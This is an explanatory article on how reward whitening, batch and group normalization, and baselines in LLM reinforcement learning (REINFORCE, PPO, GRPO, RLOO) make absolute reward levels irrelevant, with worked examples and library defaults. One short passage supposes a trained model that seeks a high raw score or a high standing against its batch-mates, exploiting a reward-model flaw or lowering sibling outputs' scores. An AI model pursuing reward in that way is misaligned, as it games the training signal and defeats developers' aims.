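# Reward whitening, batch normalization and the irrelevance of absolute reward levels

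## How a reward score becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and the developers score them and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to make outputs like the better-scoring ones more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from a second model that predicts human preferences. It is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when they come from a program that can check the output, such as a test suite for code. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) treats both as variants of a single update rule.

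In many training recipes, the training program adjusts each reward score before using it to update the model. It subtracts the average of the scores from the same round and often divides by their spread. Practitioners call this normalization or whitening. Batch normalization here means normalizing scores over a batch, not the neural-network layer of the same name. The absolute level of the scores can then have no effect on training, in which case a scorer that gave every output ten extra points would produce the same model.

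### One output, from prompt to update

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, defines a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The training program samples one output from this distribution, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward model then takes the prompt and output and returns a single number, the raw score. The output and its score together are called a rollout. The program subtracts a reference value, the baseline, from the raw score to get the advantage. If the raw score is 5 and the baseline is 4, the advantage is 1. Finally, the program computes the small change in the weights that would make this output more probable, multiplies that change by the advantage, and applies it.

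The rule behind the last step is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives it in a form that comes to this:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the output; $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to $y$, $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction in weight space that most raises the output's log-probability, and it depends only on the policy and the output. The scorer affects the update only through the multiplier $r - b$. A positive multiplier makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.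 If the multiplier is zero, the rollout contributes nothing to the update.

Why subtract a baseline at all? Suppose the policy produces five outputs with raw scores 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. With no baseline all five multipliers are positive, and the update pushes up every output it happened to sample, the worst included. The better outputs do get the larger push, and since probabilities must sum to one, the weaker outputs lose ground over many updates. But in any single update much depends on which outputs the sampling turned up. Subtracting 4 gives −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and now the update pushes the weak outputs down directly. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average update unchanged. Its average contribution is

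$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

so a good baseline removes noise and adds no bias.

### Why a reward model has no natural zero

People find it hard to give an essay 6.3 points and much easier to say which of two essays is better. Developers therefore usually train reward models on comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into all its pairs. For a pair with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model's implied probability that a person prefers the first is

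$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to raise $\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the output the person preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

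The formula that predicts human choices from reward scores uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 therefore predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two scorers. Elo ratings in chess have the same property, an analogy Christiano, Leike and colleagues draw in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots from human judgements of clips one to two seconds long, and rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation because "the position of the rewards is underdetermined by our learning problem".

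The zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, because both outputs in a pair respond to the same prompt and no comparison ties the level of scores on one prompt to the level on another. A reward model could add three points to every response about the sky and subtract three from every response about French grammar without changing its loss. Wang and colleagues report the matching result for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. There, reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt are equivalent. A real reward model is one network with shared weights, so its levels on different prompts will not vary quite independently, but training on comparisons never tests those levels. An observer can learn very little from a raw score of 5 without knowing how other outputs to that prompt score.

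The sigmoid fixes the scale of the scores but not their zero point. A difference of 1 always stands for odds of about 2.7 to 1, so doubling every score would change the predictions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) nevertheless describes the scale as arbitrary, which is true in the sense that odds of human preference have no special relation to the step size a learning algorithm needs. To correct for this, the experimenters rescaled the scores every 100,000 agent steps to zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.05, a figure they found by trial.

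Developers can set the zero point of the reward scale at several stages. For InstructGPT, they added a constant to the reward model before reinforcement learning so that the contractors' demonstration answers scored 0 on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an option in TRL, an open-source training library, that penalizes a non-zero mean during reward model training. Both methods set the zero before the policy produces any output, so the mean can drift away from zero as the policy changes and its scores change with it.

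When a grader awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the zero means something to the person who wrote the grader, but the arithmetic that follows treats these scores like any others.

### Centring, scaling and whitening

A batch is the set of rollouts, usually from many prompts, whose statistics and gradients the program computes together for one update. A group is the set of rollouts in the batch that answer the same prompt. Lambert's *Lecture 4* gives 256 to 1,024 prompts as an ordinary batch size for RLHF. A round of rollouts is often too large for the processors' memory, so programmers split it into minibatches and take a gradient step on each. It then matters whether the statistics come from the whole round or from the minibatch.

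For $n$ values $r_1, \dots, r_n$, from a batch or from a group, the mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Centring replaces each value by $r_i - \mu$. Scaling replaces it by $r_i / \sigma_r$. Whitening does both:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant, such as 0.0001, that prevents division by zero when all the values are equal. (Some code keeps the name whitening for a version that scales and then adds the mean back.) For the five rollouts above the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2:

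| Rollout | Raw score | Centred | Scaled only | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 7 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Scaling without centring leaves every multiplier positive. Centring makes some multipliers negative, however good or bad the batch is overall, because some values must fall below the mean unless all are equal.

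*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives the batch version of the formula with $n-1$ instead of $n$ under the square root, which would change rollout D's 0.5 to about 0.45. The difference is noticeable with five rollouts but negligible with a thousand. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and reward diversity, among the factors that determine how informative and how variable the result is.

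The usual argument for whitening is that it stabilizes training. Lambert explains that without it, a batch whose rewards are all high or all low can produce unusually large gradients, and a single update with such gradients can undo a lot of earlier training.

### Two algorithms, two baselines

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, takes its baseline from a learned value function, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. At each token, it predicts how much reward the finished output will bring. The advantage is the reward received minus this prediction, and it can differ from token to token. PPO also limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) does this with an objective that stops increasing once an action's probability has shifted past a set ratio in the direction the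 advantage favours. Many implementations also whiten the advantages, and Lambert's code computes the mean and standard deviation over all output tokens in the batch. A raw score then has two things subtracted from it, first the value function's prediction and then the batch mean.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm, samples many outputs from the policy for each question (64 in the main experiment), subtracts the group's mean score as a baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token of an output gets the same advantage, the output's whitened score within its group. The paper drops the value network partly because it takes memory and is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. DeepSeek's researchers also thought the method suited reward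 models, which are themselves trained on comparisons between outputs to the same question.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is closely related to GRPO, but its baseline is the mean of the *other* outputs in the group. For rollout D that mean is 3.75, so its advantage is 1.25, compared with 1 under centring. The ratio is always $G/(G-1)$ for a group of size $G$, which is $5/4$ here, so RLOO amounts to group centring with a slightly larger step.

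### Reward and reinforcement

People often say a model is "getting rewarded" without distinguishing the reward from the reinforcement. The reward is the score that the reward model or grader assigns to an output. The reinforcement is the change in the output's probability that the update produces. Wang and colleagues call the multiplier in front of the gradient the gradient coefficient, and say it sets the sign and size of the reinforcement for each token. This coefficient equals the reward in plain REINFORCE without a baseline, but differs from it once a baseline is subtracted.

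An output can receive a high reward and no reinforcement, or reinforcement without any reward. If all five outputs to a mathematics problem are correct, each has a reward of 1, but under GRPO each has an advantage of 0, so its score gives it no reinforcement. GRPO pushes the probability of a rollout with a raw score of 5 up if its group's mean is 4 and down if the mean is 8. In ordinary pretraining on text, no one assigns rewards, but the coefficient is 1 for every token, so every token is reinforced. The advantage is the main determinant of reinforcement but not the only one, because PPO's limit may cancel the push, and an update on one output also shifts the probabilities of the others, since they all share the same weights.

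None of this requires the policy to have goals. In the usual set-up, the reward model scores the output after it is complete, and the score is then used to update the weights. Over long training, though, a model could conceivably come to choose its outputs for the sake of the training signal. Two hypothetical agents of this kind are a raw-score seeker, which aims for a high recorded score for its output, and a standing seeker, which aims for a high score relative to the rest of its batch or group.

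If only one output's score can change, the two agents would behave alike, because a higher raw score also means a higher standing. They diverge when the other scores can change too. If a flaw in the reward model gives 20 to any output ending in a certain phrase, and all five rollouts end that way, a raw-score seeker gets the high score it wants on every rollout, while a standing seeker gains nothing because every advantage is zero. Only a standing seeker has a reason to take an action that leaves its own score at 5 and lowers each of its four siblings' scores by three points.

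Whether any trained model seeks either number is an open empirical question. A model might equally have learned the habits that training reinforced without having any aim about scores.

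## What the algebra shows about offsets and batch-mates

Take a batch of four rollouts with raw scores 2, 3, 5 and 6. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2.5}$, about 1.58, so whitening turns the scores into −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Add 100 to every score and the mean rises to 104, while each score stays as far from the mean as before. The whitened values are again −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. For any offset $c$,

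$$(r_i + c) - (\mu + c) = r_i - \mu,$$

and the standard deviation depends only on these differences, so it stays the same too.

With the same random seed, the offset doesn't affect the weights at any point in training. The multipliers in the first update are the same with or without it, so the weights after that update are the same. Those weights produce the same next batch of outputs, whose scores again differ only by the offset, and the same reasoning applies to every later update. PPO's clipping and its repeated passes over one batch don't change this, because the program removes the offset before it computes the loss. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, while analysing a different kind of reward, that a property of the advantages carries over to every loss that uses them.

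Suppose the policy has improved, and a later batch scores 5, 6, 8 and 9. In the first batch, the output scoring 5 had a whitened value of 0.63, and the update made it more likely. In the later batch, an output with the same score gets −1.26, and the update makes it less likely. The later scores are the earlier ones plus 3, so the general improvement, like an offset of 3, leaves the set of multipliers unchanged.

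*CoRPO* (2025), which proposes a modified GRPO, treats this as a problem because scoring an output against the mean of its sampled group ignores absolute correctness. Whether it is a problem depends on the developer's aim. Moving probability away from a 5 and towards the 8s and 9s raises the policy's average score, so the sign is right for a developer who wants a high average but wrong for one who wants to reinforce every answer above some fixed standard.

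### Each output against the rest of its batch

The batch mean includes the output's own score. Let $m_{-i}$ be the mean of the other $N-1$ scores. Then $\mu = \frac{1}{N}r_i + \frac{N-1}{N}m_{-i}$, and subtracting this from $r_i$ gives

$$r_i - \mu = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)(r_i - m_{-i}).$$

The other three outputs average 3.67, which is 1.33 below the output scoring 5. Three quarters of that gap is 1, which equals the output's centred score, 5 − 4. A centred score is therefore the output's score minus the average of its batch-mates' scores, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of rollouts. The factor is 0.75 for four rollouts and 0.98 for 64.

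The centred values always sum to zero, because the scores sum to $N\mu$ and centring subtracts $\mu$ from each of the $N$ scores. Here they are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Dividing them all by the same standard deviation keeps the sum at zero, so one output's multiplier can rise only if others fall by the same total. If the 5 becomes a 9, the mean rises to 5 and the centred values become −3, −2, 4 and 1. The improved output gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. In general, raising one score by $d$ raises its own centred value by $(1-1/N)d$ and lowers every other by $d/N$, which is $d/4$ in a group of four but only $d/1000$ in a batch of a thousand.

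Leaving the 5 alone and lowering each of the other three scores by 4 gives −2, −1, 5 and 2. Subtracting the mean of 1 again gives −3, −2, 4 and 1. By the offset result, the update is the same whether one output's score rises by 4 or all its batch-mates' scores fall by 4, because the two resulting sets of scores differ by a constant 4.

Gao and colleagues describe training of this kind as a zero-sum tournament, in which each output's payoff is its reward minus the mean of its groupmates' rewards. The multipliers, one per output, sum to zero. The changes in probability need not cancel, because each multiplier acts on a different gradient, and the gradients vary in size and overlap.

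An equivalent way of writing the update makes the disappearance of the offset easier to see. Write $g_i$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\mu)\,g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves the version of this identity with the leave-one-out baseline, and uses it to apply classical statistical results about averages over pairs. The right-hand side contains only gaps between two scores, so an offset added to every score cancels. In the example, the six pairs have gaps of 1, 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1 with or without the offset.

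### An offset without normalization

Even without normalization, an offset has no effect on the average update. Adding $c$ to every reward is the same as subtracting a baseline of $-c$, and a constant baseline averages out because $\mathbb{E}[g_i] = 0$. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, treat baselines as control variates. A control variate is a term with a known average, added to an estimate so that its fluctuations cancel some of the noise. A badly chosen one, such as a large offset, leaves the average correct but increases the noise.

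The smallest possible policy is enough to show how bad. It answers a prompt with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time, and it has a single weight, the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, as it must be. Let A score 5 and B score 3. Before the learning rate, the expected update is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 5 \;-\; 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 3 \;=\; 0.32,$$

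a modest push towards A.

With an offset of 100, each update gains an extra term equal to 100 times the average log-probability gradient of the outputs in the batch. Four sampled outputs cannot split exactly 80 to 20, so this term is never zero. It is +20 if all four are A, −5 with three A's and one B, and −30 with two of each. All of these are much larger in magnitude than the signal of 0.32. The extra term has a standard deviation of $40/\sqrt{N}$, so the batch would need about 15,600 rollouts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

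Centring removes the extra term from every update. A batch of three A's and one B scores 5, 5, 5 and 3, and the centred update is 0.375. With two of each it is 0.5, and with four A's it is 0. These updates are the same if A scores 105 and B scores 103. The average update over all possible batches is 0.24, which is three quarters of 0.32, again a factor of $1 - 1/N$.

All of this assumes that each output gets the offset once, at the end. If the policy received a reward at every token, adding a positive $c$ to each one would add $c$ times the output's length, and training would favour long outputs. An offset also matters when some rollouts don't get it, for example when unfinished outputs get a fixed penalty that doesn't include the offset.

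### Why centring keeps the average direction

The batch mean is a baseline that partly depends on the output itself, so the standard argument does not quite cover it. Let $J$ be the policy's expected raw score, so that $\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[r_i g_i]$ is the direction that raises the average score fastest. By the leave-one-out identity,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \mu)\,g_i\big] = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Big(\mathbb{E}[r_i g_i] - \mathbb{E}[m_{-i}\,g_i]\Big).$$

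The mean $m_{-i}$ comes entirely from the other rollouts. Once the prompts are fixed, the program samples each output independently, so $m_{-i}$ and $g_i$ are independent and the average of their product is the product of their averages. The average of $g_i$ is zero, so the last term drops out and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \mu)\,g_i\big] = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\nabla_\theta J.$$

Centring the rewards shortens the average step without changing its direction. The proof is the same whether $\mu$ is the mean of a group or of a whole batch with many prompts.

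*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls the group-mean version biased for this reason and uses RLOO's leave-one-out mean, whose slightly larger step gives the true gradient exactly. The shrinkage matters only in very small groups. With one output per prompt, group centring subtracts each score from itself and leaves nothing to learn from. Tucker and colleagues warn of a more general form of this problem, which comes from fitting a baseline to a batch and then using it on that same batch. A flexible enough network could match every reward in the batch and reduce the learning signal to zero. The batch mean is the mildest case because it involves fitting only one number.

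The step that separates $m_{-i}$ from $g_i$ assumes that one rollout cannot affect another's reward. This holds for a reward model with fixed weights that scores each output on its own. Gao and colleagues state the same condition and show that subtracting the group mean changes the objective when the reward depends on the whole group, as with a bonus for differing from the other answers.

The proof also covers only the first gradient step on a fresh batch. On a second pass over the same rollouts, the weights already depend on those rollouts, so the average of $g_i$ over them is no longer exactly zero. Centring cancels an offset exactly without any of these conditions, because it is just subtraction.

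### Dividing by the batch's own spread

Dividing every advantage by a fixed number only changes the step size. Tucker and colleagues describe division by a batch's standard deviation in roughly these terms, as an adaptive learning rate that limits the variance of the gradient. *REST* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states as a lemma that the whitened advantage $(r_i - \mu)/\sigma$ gives an unbiased gradient when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the true mean and standard deviation of the policy's rewards. (Strictly, it gives the true gradient divided by $\sigma$, which has the same direction.) The paper's algorithm instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the sampled group, which the lemma does not cover.

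The sampled standard deviation $\sigma_r$ depends on every score in the batch, including $r_i$, so it depends on the output whose gradient $g_i$ it divides. The average of $m_{-i}\,g_i/\sigma_r$ therefore no longer factors into a product in which one term is zero. *Cord* (2026) gives this as the main reason for not dividing its advantages by the standard deviation.

Each output's multiplier now also depends on how far apart its batch-mates are. The table follows one output that scores 5 through four batches.

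| Scores in the batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Centred value of the 5 | Whitened value of the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5, 6, 8, 9 | 7 | 1.58 | −2 | −1.26 |
| 0, 3, 5, 8 | 4 | 2.92 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2, 3, 5, 16 | 6.5 | 5.59 | −1.5 | −0.27 |

In the batch 0, 3, 5, 8 the mean is still 4, but the whitened value of the 5 is about half what it was, only because the best and worst rewards are further apart. Centring already makes the multipliers sum to zero, and whitening also makes their squares sum to $N$.

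Because of that constraint, no whitened value in a batch of $N$ can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 1.73 for four rollouts. In the last row, the output scoring 16 gets 1.70. If it scored 1,000, it would get 1.73, and the outputs scoring 2, 3 and 5 would all get about −0.58. Raising an already extreme score therefore barely changes its own whitened value but nearly erases the differences among the other outputs. When the rewards are only right or wrong, *Cord* finds that a lone success in a group of $K$ gets a weight of order $\sqrt{K}$. For a group of 64 that is about 8, against about 1 for a success in an evenly split group.

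Whitening can also reverse the average push on an output. Suppose a policy gives equal probability to four outputs scoring 2, 3, 5 and 16, and the program samples groups of two. The average score is 6.5, so the true gradient pushes the output scoring 5 down. Centring does too, with an average multiplier of −0.75. Whitening a group of two keeps only the sign of the score difference, as Gao and colleagues point out. The 5 gets +1 when its partner is the 2 or the 3, −1 when its partner is the 16, and 0 when both samples are the same output. Its average multiplier is +0.25, so training pushes it up. Pairwise whitening favours outputs that win more comparisons than they lose, which is different from favouring outputs with above-average scores.

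Two samples are the extreme case. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) derive the expected update by treating the normalization statistics as constants, which they say introduces an error of order $1/N$. That error is small when whitening across a thousand rollouts, but it matters when whitening within groups of four or eight.

Dividing an update by a number is equivalent to changing the step size only if every term is divided. Tucker and colleagues found that the published code for Q-Prop, a 2017 algorithm, divided the main term by the batch's standard deviation but didn't divide a correction term. When they divided both, Q-Prop performed about as well as the older method it was meant to improve on. Dividing only one term had introduced a bias, which was responsible for Q-Prop's gains on two simulated robot tasks.

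### Easy prompts and hard prompts

Suppose the batch has two prompts with two outputs each. The easy prompt's outputs score 8 and 9, and the hard prompt's outputs score 1 and 2. The batch mean is 5, so centring over the batch gives 3 and 4 for the easy prompt and −4 and −3 for the hard one. The update reinforces both answers to the easy prompt, including the worse one, and suppresses both answers to the hard prompt, including the better one. Centring within each prompt gives −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts.

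As proved above, both methods have the same average direction, even though their multipliers differ by 3.5 on each easy answer and −3.5 on each hard one. This difference depends on the prompt and is the same for both of its answers, so it acts as a prompt-only baseline, and its contribution to the update averages to zero over the outputs the policy might have written. Less formally, the developer chooses the prompts, so the policy can't get more easy ones by changing its outputs.

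In any single update, though, the extra 3.5 is seven times the 0.5 gap between a better answer and a worse one. It makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever it wrote on the easy prompt. A larger batch averages this noise over more rollouts but doesn't reduce the 3.5.

The best prompt-only baseline, by Gong and colleagues' account, is under suitable conditions the policy's expected score on that prompt. A group mean estimates it, and Zhou and colleagues show that as the group grows, the error in the gradient approaches what a program with the exact expected score would achieve. The price is in prompts. With a fixed budget of rollouts, more outputs per prompt means fewer prompts in the batch. Gong and colleagues write the mean squared error of the leave-one-out gradient, for $B$ prompts with $G$ outputs each, as

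$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)},$$

where $c_1$ measures how much the gradient differs from prompt to prompt, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ measure noise among outputs to the same prompt. For a fixed number of rollouts the error is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. If $c_3$ is nine times $c_1$, the best group has four outputs. They also found that the best size varied across datasets and over the course of training, so there is no single right answer.

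Training on comparisons between answers to the same prompt leaves a reward model's level on each prompt undetermined, which is a further reason to centre within prompts. Four of the six pairs in the easy-and-hard batch combine answers to different prompts, and their gaps are 6, 7, 7 and 8. If the reward model had happened to score the hard prompt's answers 7 points higher, batch centring would have given −0.5 and 0.5 on both prompts. Group centring uses only the gap of 1 within each prompt, so it gives the same result either way.

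Whitening over the batch shrinks the differences between answers to the same prompt. The standard deviation here is 3.54, and nearly all of it comes from the difference between the prompts, so the ±0.5 within each prompt becomes ±0.14. Whitening within each prompt's group would make it ±1.

Group whitening has its own side effect, because every group with any variation ends up with the same spread. Scores of 8.9 and 9 also become −1 and 1. Olaleye and colleagues show that per-prompt normalization weights each prompt by the inverse of its standard deviation, so a prompt whose answers hardly differ counts for more. For right-or-wrong rewards the weight has a simple form. If the policy gets a prompt right with probability $p$, the average update on that prompt in a very large group is

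$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

GRPO then maximizes a stretched version of the success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this result, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof. The update direction is still correct on a single prompt, but the weights differ across prompts. Scaling multiplies a prompt's weight by 3.3 at a 90% success rate and by 2 at a 50% success rate.

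*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also cautions that real groups use estimates of $p$, and group size matters a great deal. The exact weights for a group of 64 are about 3.3 and 2.0, close to the formula's values. For a group of four they are about 1.7 and 1.6, so the preference for the 90% prompt nearly vanishes, mostly because all four answers to that prompt are often right and the group then contributes nothing. Olaleye and colleagues reach the same conclusion for groups of four because the standard deviation of a mixed group can take only two values, which are close together.

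*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) makes a related criticism of mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. In these groups, the average advantage of a correct answer to a hard prompt is too low, and dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. With groups of four and a 25% success rate, the whitened value of a correct answer averages 1.25, but it would be 1.73 if calculated from the true success rate. This does not contradict the unbiasedness proof for centring alone, because groups with uniform scores have zero advantages, so discarding them changes the overall step size but not the average direction.

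### Which changes to the reward leave an update the same

The table below summarizes these results for three changes to the raw scores, assuming each change affects every rollout it is meant to and the reward contains only the scores. A prompt-specific offset is a constant that is the same for all answers to one prompt but may differ between prompts. "Averages out" means that the individual update changes but its expected value does not.

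Under whitening, multiplying every score by $k$ has no effect only while the standard deviation is much larger than the tiny constant in the denominator. If that constant is 0.0001 and a developer shrinks the four scores to 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.0006, the third whitened value falls from 0.63 to 0.39. Without whitening, multiplying every score by $k$ is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by $k$ in a plain gradient step. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, undo most of a lasting change in scale. Code that whitens over tokens instead of outputs needs separate treatment.

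| Normalization | Same offset on every score | Every score multiplied by $k > 0$ | Prompt-specific offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changed; averages out | $k$ times as large | Changed; averages out |
| Batch centring | Unchanged | $k$ times as large | Changed; averages out |
| Batch whitening | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed; the average can shift too |
| Group centring | Unchanged | $k$ times as large | Unchanged |
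| Group whitening | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

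## What published training code subtracts, and when an offset still matters

The cancellation proved above requires the program to centre one score per output and every score to receive the same constant. Published training programs often break one of these conditions. Many whiten token by token and rely on a learned value function to remove most of the scores' level. Some overwrite the scores of certain outputs with a fixed number. In both cases an offset can change the trained model.

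### OpenAI's code from 2019 and 2020

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarize articles. OpenAI published the code, and Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces the style experiments and documents the original code step by step. The original code adjusts the reward at three points before it updates the policy.

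The program first adjusts the reward model. It scores texts written by the original pretrained model, then finds the multiplier and constant that bring those scores to mean 0 and variance 1. If they average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, the multiplier is 0.5 and the constant is −3.5, so a text that used to score 9 now scores 1. Ziegler and colleagues did this to keep the scale consistent across training. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time starting with a new random final layer. Training on comparisons doesn't determine the zero point, so without this step each new reward model could have had a different reward level.

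The second adjustment is to the rewards of individual tokens. The last token of an output receives the reward model's score. Every token also receives a small penalty if the policy has become more likely to write it than the pretrained model was, which keeps the policy from drifting too far. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The program whitens all these token rewards together with a setting called `shift_mean=False`, which adds the mean back, so the standard deviation becomes 1 but the mean doesn't change. The explanation in Hugging Face's post describes this setting backwards, but the function printed beside it adds the mean back when the setting is false. The post's own test confirms this, since nine rewards with a mean of 1.6 still have a mean of 1.6 after whitening.

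The program then subtracts the value function's predictions and whitens the resulting advantages, removing their mean. An offset built into the reward model therefore disappears at the first step. If the reward level changes later, for instance because the policy has improved, reward whitening does not remove the change, so the value function and the final centring have to.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts and used a simpler normalization. After training the reward model, they shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and they did not report any rescaling. A score above 0 therefore means that a summary scored higher than the average reference summary. The InstructGPT team later shifted its reward model's scores in the same way, using its contractors' demonstrations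 as the reference.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the summarization work with open models and found results that show training on comparisons fixes the reward level only loosely. Each size of reward model was trained with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the mean score on validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while the scores from any one run had a standard deviation of only about 1.4. Two reward models trained the same way could therefore differ in level by more than the typical gap between two summaries' scores.

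### What current libraries do by default

Most open libraries now offer GRPO, and its default is the group whitening that DeepSeek described. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL library at about version 1.6.0, gives the same formula. Its `scale_rewards` option changes only the division, so each group's own mean is still subtracted. Users can turn the division off or set the option to "batch", which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The *TRL documentation* for version 0.22.1 already listed the "batch" setting. The *Advanced RL Documentation* from Unsloth, a fine-tuning software company, gives "group" as the default.

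ms-swift, a training library from the ModelScope community, has the same default in version 4.1. Swift's *REINFORCE++* also describes a second way to scale over the batch. It subtracts the group means first and then takes the standard deviation of what is left. The two versions differ when the level of the scores varies from prompt to prompt. In the earlier batch with an easy and a hard prompt, TRL's "batch" setting gives advantages of ±0.14. If the reward model had scored the hard prompt's answers 7 points higher, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the advantages ±1, a step seven times as large with the same signs. Swift's second version gives ±1 in both cases, because subtracting the group means has already removed the difference between prompts.

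| Trainer | Subtracts by default | Divides by default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Batch standard deviation; no division |
| ms-swift 4.1, GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | Batch standard deviation, before or after centring; none |
| TRL, PPO | Value prediction, then mean advantage | Standard deviation of the advantages | Reward whitening, off by default |

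ms-swift's documentation describes its "none" setting only as "No normalization", which leaves open whether the trainer still subtracts the group mean. The distinction matters for offsets, since only the subtraction cancels them.

NVIDIA's library, NeMo RL, requires each configuration to specify reward normalization and the leave-one-out baseline, which *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo* lists as required fields without default values. Newcomers to verl, another widely used library, may overlook that it generates only one output per prompt unless the user raises the number, as nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains. With one output, group centring leaves nothing to learn from, as shown above.

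Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, now in the experimental part of TRL, is based on Huang and colleagues' implementation, which subtracts the mean when it whitens the advantages. Whitening the rewards themselves was standard in OpenAI's 2019 program but is now an option that users must turn on.

The GRPO defaults in the table cancel offsets exactly. PPO is more complicated because the program centres a quantity that was already computed using the value function.

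### A value function at the wrong level

PPO programs usually calculate advantages by generalized advantage estimation. For each token the program first computes how much better things turned out than the value function had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the prediction made just before that token, and the prediction after the last token counts as 0. The advantage of a token adds up these surprises from that token to the end of the output, with less weight on later ones:

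$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

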